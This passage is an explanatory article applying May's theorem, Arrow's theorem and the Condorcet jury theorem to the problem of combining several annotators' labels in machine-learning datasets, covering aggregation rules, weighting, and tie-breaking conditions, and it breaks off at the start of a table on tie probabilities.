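# Arrow's theorem, May's theorem and the Condorcet jury theorem as limits on combining human labels

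## How several people's labels become one

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A labeller might record whether a comment is toxic, name the objects in a photograph, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Dataset builders often give the same example to several people, since any one of them may make a mistake or hold an unusual view. When the labels differ, the builders need a rule for combining them into one. May's theorem, Arrow's theorem and the Condorcet jury theorem are relevant to such rules. All three come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes or opinions into collective decisions.

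Suppose that five people read the comment "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" and that each of them marks it toxic or acceptable. Their answers make one row of a table:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | toxic | toxic | acceptable | toxic | acceptable |

An *annotator* is a person who labels items, and an *item* is the thing labelled, here the comment. A *profile* is the full record of which annotator gave which label. A large dataset has thousands of such rows, usually with many blanks, because collecting a label from every person on every item would cost too much (Kruger, Endriss and colleagues, 2014, *Axiomatic Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*).

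An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns every possible profile into a collective result, which may be a label, a set of tied labels or a ranking. It has to cover every profile because the builders usually choose the rule before they know how the labels will fall. The usual choice is the *plurality rule*, under which the label chosen most often wins. With two labels this is *majority rule*, under which the comment above is toxic by three votes to two. The builders can also keep the distribution itself, 60% toxic and 40% acceptable, as a *soft label* instead of picking a winner. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) attributes the default use of majority voting to standard training procedures, which could not handle more than one answer per example.

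### Properties of aggregation rules

Five annotators choosing between two labels can produce 2⁵ = 32 different rows. If the result for each row may be toxic, acceptable or a tie, there are 3³² possible aggregation rules, about 1.85 quadrillion. Nobody can inspect them one by one, so theorists write down properties that a rule ought to have and work out which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a similar count to explain this approach.

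People who ask for a "neutral" rule may mean either of two properties. One is equal treatment of annotators, called *anonymity*, which means that swapping the annotators' identities never changes the result. A rule that counts annotator 1's label twice violates anonymity. Under that rule, the comment above is toxic by four to two, but if annotators 1 and 3 exchange labels, the count becomes three to three, even though the five labels are the same. The extreme violation is a *dictatorship*, a rule whose result always follows one fixed annotator. A project in which the lead reviewer labels everything and always has the last word uses a dictatorship in this technical sense, even if it employs many other annotators.

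The other property is *label neutrality*, which means that renaming the labels renames the result in the same way, so no label has a built-in advantage. A rule that calls a comment toxic only when at least four of the five annotators say so, and acceptable otherwise, breaks label neutrality even though it treats all five annotators alike. A dictatorship, in which one annotator's label is always the result, satisfies label neutrality but does not treat the annotators alike.

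Designers sometimes want to violate label neutrality, much as a criminal court presumes innocence, but they can also do so by accident. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a procedure in which eleven language models label texts and the most frequent label wins, with ties broken alphabetically. Eleven models can split five, five and one over three labels. If the tied labels are "acceptable" and "toxic" and the alphabetically first label wins, the text is labeled acceptable. If the designers had used "abusive" instead of "toxic", the same split would have labeled the text abusive.

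Anonymity and label neutrality remove nearly all of the 1.85 quadrillion rules. Under anonymity, the result can depend only on the number of toxic labels, from zero to five, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 rules. Under label neutrality, the result for two toxic labels also determines the result for three, the result for one determines the result for four, and the result for none determines the result for five, which leaves 27 rules.

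"Neutral" has yet another sense in the annotation literature. *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources* (Endriss and Fernández, 2013) uses it for symmetry between items, meaning that two comments with the same pattern of labels must get the same collective label. A rule that requires four votes for comments about politicians and three for all others is not neutral in this sense. Kruger and colleagues therefore gave separate names to symmetry between annotators, between items and between labels, and *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) also lists the three separately.

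*Item independence* requires the collective label of an item to depend only on the labels given to that item, which is a separate condition from even-handedness between items. Endriss and Fernández proposed several rules that deliberately break it. One of them weights each label by how often the annotator chooses the other one, so a "toxic" from somebody who marks 80% of comments toxic counts for only 0.2. If the three toxic labels in the example all come from such people, they add up to 0.6. If the two annotators who answered "acceptable" each use the two labels equally often, their labels add up to 1.0, and the comment becomes acceptable. The rule is still anonymous, because it treats annotators with the same record the same way.

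*Positive responsiveness* requires that when an annotator switches to a label that was winning or tied, that label ends up the sole winner. A rule that declares a tie unless at least four of the five annotators agree does not meet this requirement. Two toxic labels and three acceptable ones give a tie, and if one annotator switches from acceptable to toxic, the result is still a tie. Majority rule is the only one of the 27 remaining rules that is positively responsive.

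Finally, a *resolute rule* always returns exactly one label. Majority rule is resolute for five annotators and two labels if everybody answers, but not for four annotators, who may split two against two. Endriss and Fernández tossed a coin in such cases. This gives a single label, but the same profile can get a different label each time, so the procedure is no longer a function of the profile.

### Four forms of input

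So far each annotator has given one label per item. Endriss and Fernández call this plain annotation and describe it as the most common form. They argue that the plurality rule is the only reasonable choice for a builder who looks at one item at a time and has only plain labels to go on. May's theorem covers the case of two labels.

Annotators may instead rank three or more options, say three chatbot answers from best to worst. Arrow's theorem governs rankings, and it turns on a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how annotators order those two. The Borda count, a scoring rule named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, breaks it. With three answers, each annotator's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. Let three annotators rank A over B over C, and let two rank B over C over A.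 Then B beats A by 12 points to 11. Now the two move C to the bottom and rank B over A over C. A beats B by 13 to 12, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. (Some projects collect ratings, such as scores from 1 to 100. Ratings contain more information than rankings, but only if a 70 means much the same to everyone who gives it.)

Chatbot training often uses pairwise comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) sets out the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators judge which outputs are better by some criterion, the developers combine the judgements where several people saw the same outputs, a second model learns from the results to score any output, and the developers tune the chatbot towards higher scores. A single pair is an item with two possible labels, "first" and "second", so May's theorem applies to it. With three options,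 majority preferences can form a cycle. If three annotators rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences then give no best answer and no ranking, although each annotator has both. Combining comparisons into a ranking therefore falls under Arrow's theorem.

The remaining form is a set of logically linked questions. Imagine a guideline that defines harassment as a comment that is both insulting and aimed at a particular person, and three annotators who all apply it correctly:

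| | Insulting? | Aimed at a person? | Harassment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Annotator 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers contradict the guideline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same pattern with a court of three judges who must decide whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. Labels on different items can also be linked. Endriss and Fernández give the example of word pairs, where if the collective labels make A a synonym of B and B a synonym of C, they should not make A an antonym of C. A family of impossibility results related to Arrow's theorem covers linked questions.

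### Where the theorems come from

Nicolas de Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785, in the same essay as the paradox of circular majorities. It concerns *competence*, the probability that an annotator gives the correct label where there is one. If two labels are possible and annotators judge independently, each with the same competence above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as their number grows. The theorem was largely forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, earlier writers studied the properties of particular voting procedures, whereas Kenneth Arrow began with the properties and asked which procedures have them. In 1951 he showed that with three or more options,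 the only rules that turn every profile of rankings into a collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives are dictatorships. Kenneth May used the same method in 1952 to show that with two labels, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every profile and is anonymous, label-neutral and positively responsive. The application to annotation dates from Endriss and Fernández's 2013 paper, and Kruger and colleagues followed a year later with proofs about which properties single out which annotation rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the whole development of an AI system, where labelling is one of several stages at which people's conflicting views have to be combined.

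### Two readings of a label

What these theorems mean for a dataset depends on whether there is a correct answer apart from the labels. When five dermatologists look at a photograph of a mole and mark it malignant or benign, the mole is already one or the other, and a biopsy could show which. Each label is a noisy report of that fact, and a good rule for combining the labels tends to find the correct answer. When five people say whether a joke offends them, there may be no correct answer beyond their own judgements. The dataset should then represent those judgements, and a good rule does so fairly.

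The jury theorem belongs to the first reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the existence of a correct answer, fixed independently of the vote, as the central philosophical commitment of all theorems of this type; without it, "competence" has no meaning. May's and Arrow's theorems don't refer to a correct answer and fit more naturally with the second reading, where the aim is a fair procedure. They still hold mathematically for the dermatologists, but how desirable their conditions are depends on the reading. Endriss and Fernández, who mostly have the first reading in mind, say that fairness to annotators is not their goal. They accept anonymity only as a sensible default when nothing is known about who is more expert, and they reject item independence because an annotator's other labels reveal bias. Correcting for that bias is much harder to justify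 on the second reading, because discounting the "toxic" labels of somebody who uses them often may penalize that person for having strict standards.

Coyne makes a finer distinction, between three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature. The first role fits the reading of labels as reports, with the designers' verdict as the correct answer, and the third fits the reading of labels as judgements to represent. The second is harder to place, because Coyne allows the evidence to be about what a community believes, which is a matter of fact but takes the form of a distribution. If the builders want to know how a community regards the comment about voting, 60% is already their estimate (a rough one, from five people), and recording only "toxic" discards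 it. For an objective fact, Coyne thinks a single yes or no may be defensible, by reasoning in the style of Condorcet. Where annotators have authority, choosing between a single answer and a distribution needs a moral argument.

Critics of current practice think builders are far too quick to assume that a question has a correct answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and objects to statistical models that treat annotators as noisy sensors and so count differing views as error. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* adds that a single label favours whichever group is most represented among the annotators. Both criticisms apply strongly to toxicity and offence, where people's judgements vary with their background. They apply much less to the mole, where a majority can be wrong and a biopsy can show it. Many labelling tasks mix the two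 kinds of question. For example, there is a correct answer to whether a comment contains a word from a fixed list of slurs, but there may be none to whether it goes too far. Coyne recommends splitting such tasks into their separate dimensions and choosing a way of combining the labels for each.

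## May's theorem: when majority is the only even-handed rule

Builders who split a labelling task into separate yes-or-no questions still need a rule for each question, and for two labels the choice is very narrow. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Translated from voting to annotation, they are:

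1. The rule accepts every possible profile and gives it exactly one result, which is the first label, the second label or a tie.
2. The rule is anonymous, so swapping annotators' identities never changes the result.
3. The rule is label-neutral, so swapping the two labels throughout the profile swaps them in the result.
4. The rule is positively responsive, so extra support for a winning or tied label makes that label the sole winner.

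May also allowed voters to be indifferent. In annotation, the equivalent is a blank, left when someone skips a comment. Support for "toxic" therefore increases when an annotator switches from acceptable to toxic, from acceptable to blank, or from blank to toxic.

### The proof with five annotators

Five annotators who each answer toxic, acceptable or leave a blank can produce 3⁵ = 243 different rows. Under anonymity, the result depends only on the number of toxic labels and the number of acceptable ones, and there are 21 possible pairs of these numbers.

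Three of the pairs are equal: 0–0, 1–1 and 2–2. Suppose that a rule declares a comment toxic at 2–2. Now swap the labels, so that everyone who answered toxic answers acceptable and the other way round. By label neutrality, the result must become acceptable. But the new row also has two labels of each kind, so by anonymity the result must still be toxic. Both can't be true, and the same argument excludes "acceptable" as the result at 2–2. The only result left is a tie. (What a project should do with a tie is a separate problem.)

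The other 18 pairs form nine couples, such as 3–2 with 2–3, and label neutrality requires the two results in a couple to mirror each other. A rule could still treat each couple in three ways, so 3⁹ = 19,683 rules remain. Positive responsiveness rules out all but one. If a comment has three toxic labels and two acceptable ones, blanking out one toxic label gives a 2–2 tie. Restoring that label adds support for "toxic" from a tied position, so "toxic" must be the sole winner. For a 4–1 comment, we can blank out three toxic labels to get to 1–1 and restore them one at a time. "Toxic" wins at 2–1 and still wins at 3–1 and 4–1. The same steps work for a lead of any size and any number of annotators, and label neutrality gives the matching result when "acceptable" leads.

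If the project doesn't allow blanks, five annotators can never split evenly, so the argument can't start from an even split. Suppose instead that a comment with three toxic votes and two acceptable votes (3–2) came out as acceptable or tied. By label neutrality, a 2–3 comment would then come out as toxic or tied. If one annotator on the 2–3 comment switches from acceptable to toxic, the count becomes 3–2, and by positive responsiveness the result must be toxic, which contradicts the supposition.

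None of the four conditions is redundant. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives, for each condition, a rule that breaks it and keeps the other three. Majority rule with annotator 1 counted twice breaks only anonymity. A rule under which "toxic" needs more than twice as many labels as "acceptable" to win breaks only label neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless the annotators are unanimous breaks only positive responsiveness. The first condition fails if the rule returns both labels as separate answers when the counts are equal. It also fails if a project discards every comment on which fewer than four of five annotators agree, because the rule then gives no result for those profiles. If the project instead describes the discarded comments as ties, it satisfies the first condition but breaks positive responsiveness.

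May concluded that any rule other than majority must sometimes give no definite result, favour one person, favour one option, or fail to respond to what people want. This is useful even to a project team that doesn't plan to use majority rule, because the team can work out which condition it is giving up and whether it has a good reason.

*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training chatbot safety filters, shows how easily a project can depart from the theorem's conditions. At least three annotators from a team of twelve labeled each conversation safe or unsafe, and the builders used the majority label directly for the user's prompt. For the chatbot's response, they accepted a majority for "safe", but after a majority for "unsafe" they asked a panel of language models whether the response itself was harmful. This was reasonable, because the annotators might have been reacting to the prompt.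 But the procedure for responses treats the two labels differently, so May's theorem does not justify it.

### More than two labels

May thought that settling the case of two options would also settle cases with more, because a group's choice among many options could be built up from its choices between pairs. Hansen quotes Arrow's reply that this works only if the pairwise choices form an order. Majority choices may form a cycle. Arrow added that with more than two options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality rule and adding up ranks.

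But adding up ranks requires everyone to rank the options, and most annotators give only a label. Goodin and List proved in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) that when each person names one option or abstains, plurality rule is the only rule that satisfies May's conditions, however many options there are.

Kruger and colleagues extended the result to the kind of data that annotation projects actually have, with many items and many gaps. In their model there is an unlimited pool of possible annotators, each of whom may label some items and skip others, and the rule assigns every item a set of labels. The set contains several labels if there is a tie and none if nobody has labelled the item. They proved that a rule has the following five properties if and only if it is the plurality rule:

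- nontriviality, meaning that an item with at least one label from an annotator gets at least one collective label;
- item independence;
- anonymity;
- label neutrality;
- positive responsiveness, in the sense that if somebody new labels an item with one of its winning labels, that label becomes the sole winner.

Item independence lets us consider each item separately, and anonymity means that only the count for each label matters. By label neutrality, two labels with equal counts must both win or both lose. Suppose four annotators call a comment an insult, two call it a threat and one calls it spam, and "threat" is among the winners. If a new annotator answers "threat", the count becomes 4–3–1 and "threat" is the sole winner. If another does the same, the count becomes 4–4–1 and "threat" is still the sole winner. But "insult" now has the same count and loses, which contradicts label neutrality.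 So a label can never win while another has more support. Nontriviality means that at least one label must win, so the winners are all the labels that share the highest count.

This proof relies on adding annotators, so it needs a rule that covers any number of them. Goodin and List have a version for a fixed number. It again starts from 4–2–1 with "threat" among the winners, and two annotators then switch from "insult" to "threat". This changes the count to 2–4–1 and makes "threat" the sole winner. Swapping the names "insult" and "threat" in the original profile also gives 2–4–1, but label neutrality then puts "insult" among the winners, which contradicts the first result.

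Even-handedness between items is not in the list because it follows from the other five properties. A project that requires four out of five votes to call a comment about a politician toxic, but three for any other comment, therefore also breaks label neutrality, since only two votes are needed to call the comment about a politician "acceptable".

All this assumes that no annotator gives the same item two labels, but Kruger and colleagues point out that some projects ask for every label that applies. Goodin and List show that May's conditions no longer single out one rule under such instructions. The conditions permit approval voting, in which the label with the most ticks wins, but also a variant in which each tick counts for half if the annotator ticked two labels. Goodin and List single out approval voting by strengthening anonymity, so that the result must stay the same even if somebody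 shuffles the ticks for one label among the annotators and leaves the other ticks where they are. Kruger and colleagues think the better choice depends on what the annotators mean. Someone who ticks both "insult" and "threat" because they can't decide between them has arguably split one vote, whereas someone who thinks the comment is both has cast two.

Another question is whether to collect single labels at all. Goodin and List defend plurality rule only when single votes are all the information available, and they repeat an example by the theorist Peter Fishburn that is easy to adapt to labels. Suppose 34 people call a comment acceptable, 33 call it an insult and 33 call it a threat. "Acceptable" wins. If the builders had asked for rankings, they might have found that the other 66 people all put "acceptable" last, so that about two thirds of the annotators preferred either of the losing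 labels to the winner. The single labels don't contain this information, so no rule applied to them could correct the problem.

### Weighted rules

Builders who find plurality too crude often weight the labels, for example by counting those from trusted annotators more heavily. Kruger and colleagues call a rule *grounded* if it never assigns an item a label that no annotator gave it. Their second theorem shows that a rule is nontrivial and grounded if and only if it is a weighted plurality rule, so the family of weighted plurality rules includes almost every rule.

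The theorem covers so much because the weights may depend on the annotator, the item, the label and the entire profile. We can write any nontrivial and grounded rule in this form by putting the annotators in a fixed order. For each winning label, the first annotator who chose it gets weight 1, and all other weights are 0. Each winner then has a total of 1 and each loser has 0, so the weighted count gives the same result as the rule.

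Even a rule that always picks the least popular label among those the annotators used is a weighted plurality rule. Annotators 1, 2 and 4 called the comment about voting toxic, while annotators 3 and 5 called it acceptable, so this rule labels it acceptable. A weighted count gives the same result if annotator 3 has weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0.

The rule would not count as weighted voting if the builders had to fix a weight for each annotator before seeing any labels. To produce the perverse results, annotators 1 and 2 together would have to outweigh 3, 4 and 5, while annotators 3 and 4 would have to outweigh 1, 2 and 5. Adding these requirements and cancelling leaves zero greater than twice annotator 5's weight, which is impossible unless weights can be negative. Documentation that describes a dataset's labels as "weighted" therefore gives readers very little information unless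 it also gives the formula for the weights.

The theorem does exclude any rule that outputs a label that no annotator chose, though builders may sometimes want such a rule. If half the annotators rate an answer "good" and half rate it "bad", "medium" could be a sensible summary. Kruger and colleagues mention this case and set it aside, because such a rule has to take account of what the labels mean.

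### Anonymity and known skill

Suppose two dermatologists call the mole malignant and three first-year students call it benign. Under majority rule, the label is benign. Anonymity requires the builders to accept this result, since the rule may not take qualifications into account. Goodin and List defend May's conditions for ordinary elections but concede that some of them may need relaxing for expert panels. A similar objection applies to judgements with no correct answer. Bachmann and colleagues, who discuss public control over AI systems, argue that people whom a system affects more may deserve more say, which anonymity also rules out.

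A rule can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. For example, a rule that declares every comment a tie is anonymous and label-neutral. May's theorem excludes this rule by requiring positive responsiveness, which means that extra support for a label must turn a tie into a win for that label.

Anonymity is a sensible default for crowdworkers, since builders usually know little about them. It rules out weights based on who an annotator is, such as extra weight for a medical degree, but allows weights based on their labelling record. A project can mix in twenty comments with known answers and weight each annotator by their score on them without violating anonymity, though this does violate item independence.

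Where labels record judgements, the defence is more direct. May himself remarked that "equality" was the more usual name for the condition. Whether it is the right formalization of equality is less clear. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, argue that it asks for more than equality requires, and their example carries over to labelling. Put nine annotators into three teams of three, take the majority in each team, and then take the majority of the teams. Let annotators 1 to 5 answer toxic and 6 to 9 answer acceptable:

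| | Team 1 (annotators 1–3) | Team 2 (annotators 4–6) | Team 3 (annotators 7–9) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | toxic 3–0 | toxic 2–1 | acceptable 3–0 | toxic |
| After annotators 5 and 9 exchange labels | toxic 3–0 | acceptable 2–1 | acceptable 2–1 | acceptable |

There are five toxic labels both times, so the rule isn't anonymous. Yet nobody has a special role in it. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule *equitable* if, for any two people, the whole group can be rearranged so that the first takes the second's place, without ever changing the outcome. The team rule passes this test, while a dictatorship fails it. If all nine annotators answer, the team rule is also label-neutral and positively responsive, so May's conclusion no longer follows when equity replaces anonymity.

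Equitable rules, which give each person the same role, can be very far from majority rule. Bartholdi and colleagues describe one for 100 people in a ten-by-ten grid, where any full row and full column that agree with each other can decide the outcome. That takes only 19 people. They prove that under an equitable rule, the number needed can never fall below the square root of the group's size, here ten. They also show that for most large groups, majority is the only label-neutral and responsive rule that gives every pair of people the same role. So May's conclusion usually requires more than an equal role for each person, but less than full anonymity. If a builder buys labels from three contractors with three labelers each, and takes the majority of the contractors' majorities, a label with four of the nine votes can win.

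### Label neutrality and the cost of errors

A chatbot makes a much worse mistake by overlooking a message from a suicidal user than by offering a helpline number to somebody who was joking. A project labelling such messages could reasonably decide that two votes out of five are enough for "at risk", deliberately breaking label neutrality.

An asymmetric rule can also work in the other direction. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe a set of safety classifiers trained on 6,885 Polish texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. To get yes-or-no labels for testing the classifiers, they count a text as hateful, for example, if at least 60% of its raters said it was. This requires five votes whether a text has seven or eight raters. Five out of eight is an ordinary majority, but with seven raters, a text that four people call hateful counts as not hateful.

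The main argument for keeping the labels neutral anyway is that how much harm an error does depends on who will use the classifier, and the people combining the labels usually can't know that. Wróbel and colleagues trained their models on the percentage of raters who chose each category, and they let users decide how high a score should trigger action. Two versions of their smaller model, which share training data and procedure and differ only in a corrected threshold for crime, show how much this decision can matter. The correction cut false alarms on real user prompts from 1.20% to 0.63%, but on a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, it also cut the share of harmful content caught from 70% to 56%. That trade-off might suit a discussion forum but not a service for teenagers. If the builders had put the asymmetry into the labels, they would have made the decision for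 both.

This defence is convincing for projects that keep the percentages. It is weaker for projects that keep only the winning label, because a message with two "at risk" votes out of five then gets the same label in the training data as a message with none.

Kruger and colleagues allow "don't know" as an option, and label neutrality then requires treating it like any other label. If three annotators choose "don't know" and two choose "toxic", the collective label is "don't know", even though everyone who had an opinion agreed. Most builders would prefer to treat those three answers as blanks, and they can do so while staying neutral between the remaining labels.

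### Item independence and annotators' habits

Annotation researchers reject item independence more often than any other premise. *Collective Annotation* (Endriss, 2014) shows why with an example. Ten crowdworkers judged whether one text implied another. The first was about the "erosion" of the popularity of the SPD, a German political party, and the second stated that the party's popularity was growing. Seven of the ten said yes, which is clearly wrong.

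Endriss's rule starts with the items on which the annotators agree most strongly and accepts the majority label for each. As it works through the dataset, it drops any annotator who has disagreed with more than 15 of the accepted labels. On the item about the SPD, the annotators voted seven to three for the wrong answer. The rule reached this item 631st of 800, and by then it had dropped six of the seven, who had between 19 and 148 disagreements each. The four remaining annotators had at most two disagreements each, and they voted three to one for the correct answer. An item-independent rule can use only the seven-to-three vote.

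One simulation gives a rough idea of how much the premise can reduce accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares majority voting with the Dawid–Skene method, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's error rates from their labels across all items. With five annotators per item, drawn from a pool of twelve that included two adversarial ones, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. Simply weighting votes by estimated reliability recovered 88.1%. Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority voting fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points when mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when the annotators' errors depended on which label was correct. The simulation probably makes Dawid–Skene look better than it would with real annotators,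 who get tired and find some items harder than others.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* uses the simpler approach, an equal-weight majority, because it is easy to interpret and needs no training data. The paper also cites earlier studies in which majority voting did better than Dawid–Skene with ten to twenty fairly good annotators, where the more complex model tended to fit noise. So whether looking across items helps, and by how much, depends on the annotators. A builder with a few careless or malicious crowdworkers has much more to gain from it than one with a dozen competent annotators.

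Item independence also makes labels easier to check. Anyone can confirm a plurality label by reading one row of the table, and the label stays the same when the project adds more comments. Under a rule that uses labels from other items, a comment's label can change because one of its annotators labelled something else. This matters if people may contest a label, for instance after a platform used it to remove their post. Correcting for an annotator's habits also requires an assumption about where those habits come from. Kruger and colleagues say their corrections assume that everyone is sincerely trying to label accurately, which they admit is often untrue of crowdsourcing.

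### Results that depend on one vote

Positive responsiveness attracts less criticism, but it rules out the cautious policy of declaring a tie unless one label has a clear lead. It requires a result of 501 votes to 499 to be as definite as one of 1,000 to none. Kruger and colleagues drop it for their bias-correcting rules because they don't want a vote from a heavily biased annotator to be enough to break a tie. They require only that extra support never harm a winning label.

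The usual defence of this premise is that any required lead is arbitrary. If 501 votes are too few, it is hard to say why 550 should be enough. That argument has some force when the project must label every item. But if the project can send doubtful items to a second round of annotation, a required lead is a reasonable way to choose them, and the builders lose little by giving up the premise.

### Even-handed rules, accuracy and groups

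With two labels, majority rule treats both the annotators and the labels even-handedly. Anonymity and label neutrality alone would still allow thousands of rules for five annotators who may skip. Majority is the only one left because May also requires positive responsiveness and a result for every profile. With more labels or more items, ruling out other rules depends heavily on item independence, which is also the premise that builders have the best practical reasons to give up.

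None of May's premises refers to a correct answer, so accuracy needs a separate argument with assumptions about how often annotators are right. In one such argument, *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2025) derives how much annotation noise majority voting can tolerate and still be the best way to recover the true labels. Beyond those limits, majority voting still satisfies all of May's conditions, but another rule may recover more of the true labels.

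The even-handedness in the theorem also applies only to individuals, not to groups. If two in every five annotators come from a community that finds a certain phrase threatening, and the other three never do, the two will be outvoted on every comment that contains it, even though every annotator has the same influence. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) raises this problem for safety data, where a model trained on majority labels would not learn that some groups regard certain content as harmful.

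## Ties and the limits of even-handed tie-breaking

May's theorem allows majority rule to return a tie, but most training procedures need a single label for every comment. The proof of the theorem showed why an even-handed rule can't supply one when four annotators split 2–2. Label neutrality requires that swapping the labels reverse the result, while anonymity requires that the swap leave it unchanged. Only a tie meets both requirements, so no deterministic rule for four annotators can be anonymous, label-neutral and resolute. The argument doesn't use positive responsiveness, so the result holds even for rules that violate it. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives the same proof for two voters and two options and calls the result the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (another word for resoluteness).

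With two labels, ties can't occur if the number of annotators is odd and they all answer. With more than two, the condition for avoiding ties depends on whether annotators rank the labels or just pick one.

### Ranked options

The economist Hervé Moulin found the condition for rankings in 1983, and Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, restate it. Let n annotators each rank m options. There is a rule that always picks a single winner, treats annotators and options alike, and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, if and only if

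gcd(n, m!) = 1.

Here m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m, and gcd is the greatest common divisor. The condition therefore means that no prime number up to m divides the number of annotators.

| Ranked options | Numbers of annotators from 2 to 13 that meet the condition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 |
| 3 or 4 | 5, 7, 11, 13 |
| 5 or 6 | 7, 11, 13 |
| 7 to 10 | 11, 13 |

To see why, suppose five annotators rank three chatbot answers, A, B and C. An even-handed rule is forced into a tie only if we can rename the answers without changing how many annotators gave each ranking. If swapping A and B leaves these counts unchanged, then as many annotators prefer A to B as prefer B to A, so the number of annotators is even. If renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves them unchanged, then the six possible rankings form two groups of three, with equal counts within each group,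 so the number of annotators is a multiple of three. Five is neither even nor a multiple of three, so the counts always distinguish the three answers and the rule can pick one. If three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the counts don't distinguish them and the rule can't pick one.

The condition guarantees only that some such rule exists. Bubboloni and Gori point out that the Borda count can return a tie in every case except two options and an odd number of voters. If two annotators rank A-B-C and the other three rank B-A-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively, A and B tie on 11 Borda points each. Three of the five annotators prefer A to B, so the builders can break the tie in A's favour without giving any person or answer a special position.

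The ban on choosing an option that everyone ranks below another also matters. Suppose two annotators rank A-B-C and B-A-C. An even-handed rule can't choose between A and B, but without the ban it could choose C, which both annotators put last. Xia reports Moulin's condition for rules without this ban: an even-handed, resolute rule for n annotators and m options fails to exist exactly when m is a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1. With two annotators, the only such divisor is 2, and no sum of twos makes three. So a rule exists for three options, but it has to pick C in this example.

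Builders who want a complete collective ranking cannot use this escape. Any ranking of the three answers puts either A above B or B above A, and swapping the two names reverses that order but leaves the profile unchanged. Bubboloni and Gori (2019) report in *Breaking ties in collective decision making* that, if nothing else is required of the rule, an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule for collective rankings exists if and only if gcd(n, m!) = 1.

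They also show that a project that divides its annotators into groups, and requires equal treatment only within each group, can resolve every tie as long as no prime up to m, the number of labels, divides all the group sizes. A lead reviewer and three other annotators meet this condition, since the group sizes are 1 and 3. With two labels, the lead's side can win every 2–2 split. Two senior and two junior annotators don't meet it because 2 divides both group sizes, and a split with one senior and one junior on each side can't be resolved.

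### One label per annotator

Most annotators choose a single label instead of ranking the options. Suppose two of five annotators call a comment an insult, two call it a threat and one calls it spam. If they had ranked the labels, the annotator who chose "spam" would have put either "insult" or "threat" higher, which would have broken the tie between them. With single labels, swapping the names "insult" and "threat" leaves the counts at 2–2–1, so an even-handed rule can't pick either of them.

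An even-handed rule could still pick "spam", the only label with a unique count. Xia's results imply that with three labels, an anonymous, label-neutral and resolute rule exists whenever the number of annotators isn't a multiple of three. But when the annotators split 2–2–1, the rule must pick the least popular label, and when they split 2–2–0, it must pick the label nobody chose. With five labels, such a rule may not exist even when the number of annotators isn't a multiple of five. For example, seven annotators can split 2–2–1–1–1, which leaves no label with a unique count.

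No builder would want such a rule, so it makes sense to also require that a label never beat one with more votes. An even-handed rule then can't resolve any tie for first place. With two labels, an odd number of annotators prevents such ties. With three or more labels, any panel of at least two annotators can produce one. An even panel can split equally between two labels, and in an odd panel one annotator can choose a third label while the rest split equally between the other two.

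An odd number of voters can still tie when there are three labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators who tend to agree, and they prefer an odd number of groups because they think it eliminates ties. But their sentiment data has three labels (positive, negative and neutral), so three groups can give three different answers. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, three workers labelled each item in the last stage of annotation, and all three disagreed on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%). Ties are less common with a larger odd panel, but they are still possible. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses 21 language-model judges and three labels to check product data, gives 9–9–3 as a possible split and reports ties in well under 1% of samples.

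### How often ties occur

With two labels, we can calculate how often an even number of annotators will tie. Suppose that n annotators judge independently and that each has competence p. The probability of a tie is the number of ways to choose which half of the annotators are right, multiplied by the probability of each way:

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) × pⁿᐟ² × (1 − p)ⁿᐟ².

| Annotators | Ties at competence 0.5 | Ties at competence 0.7 |
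|---|---|---|
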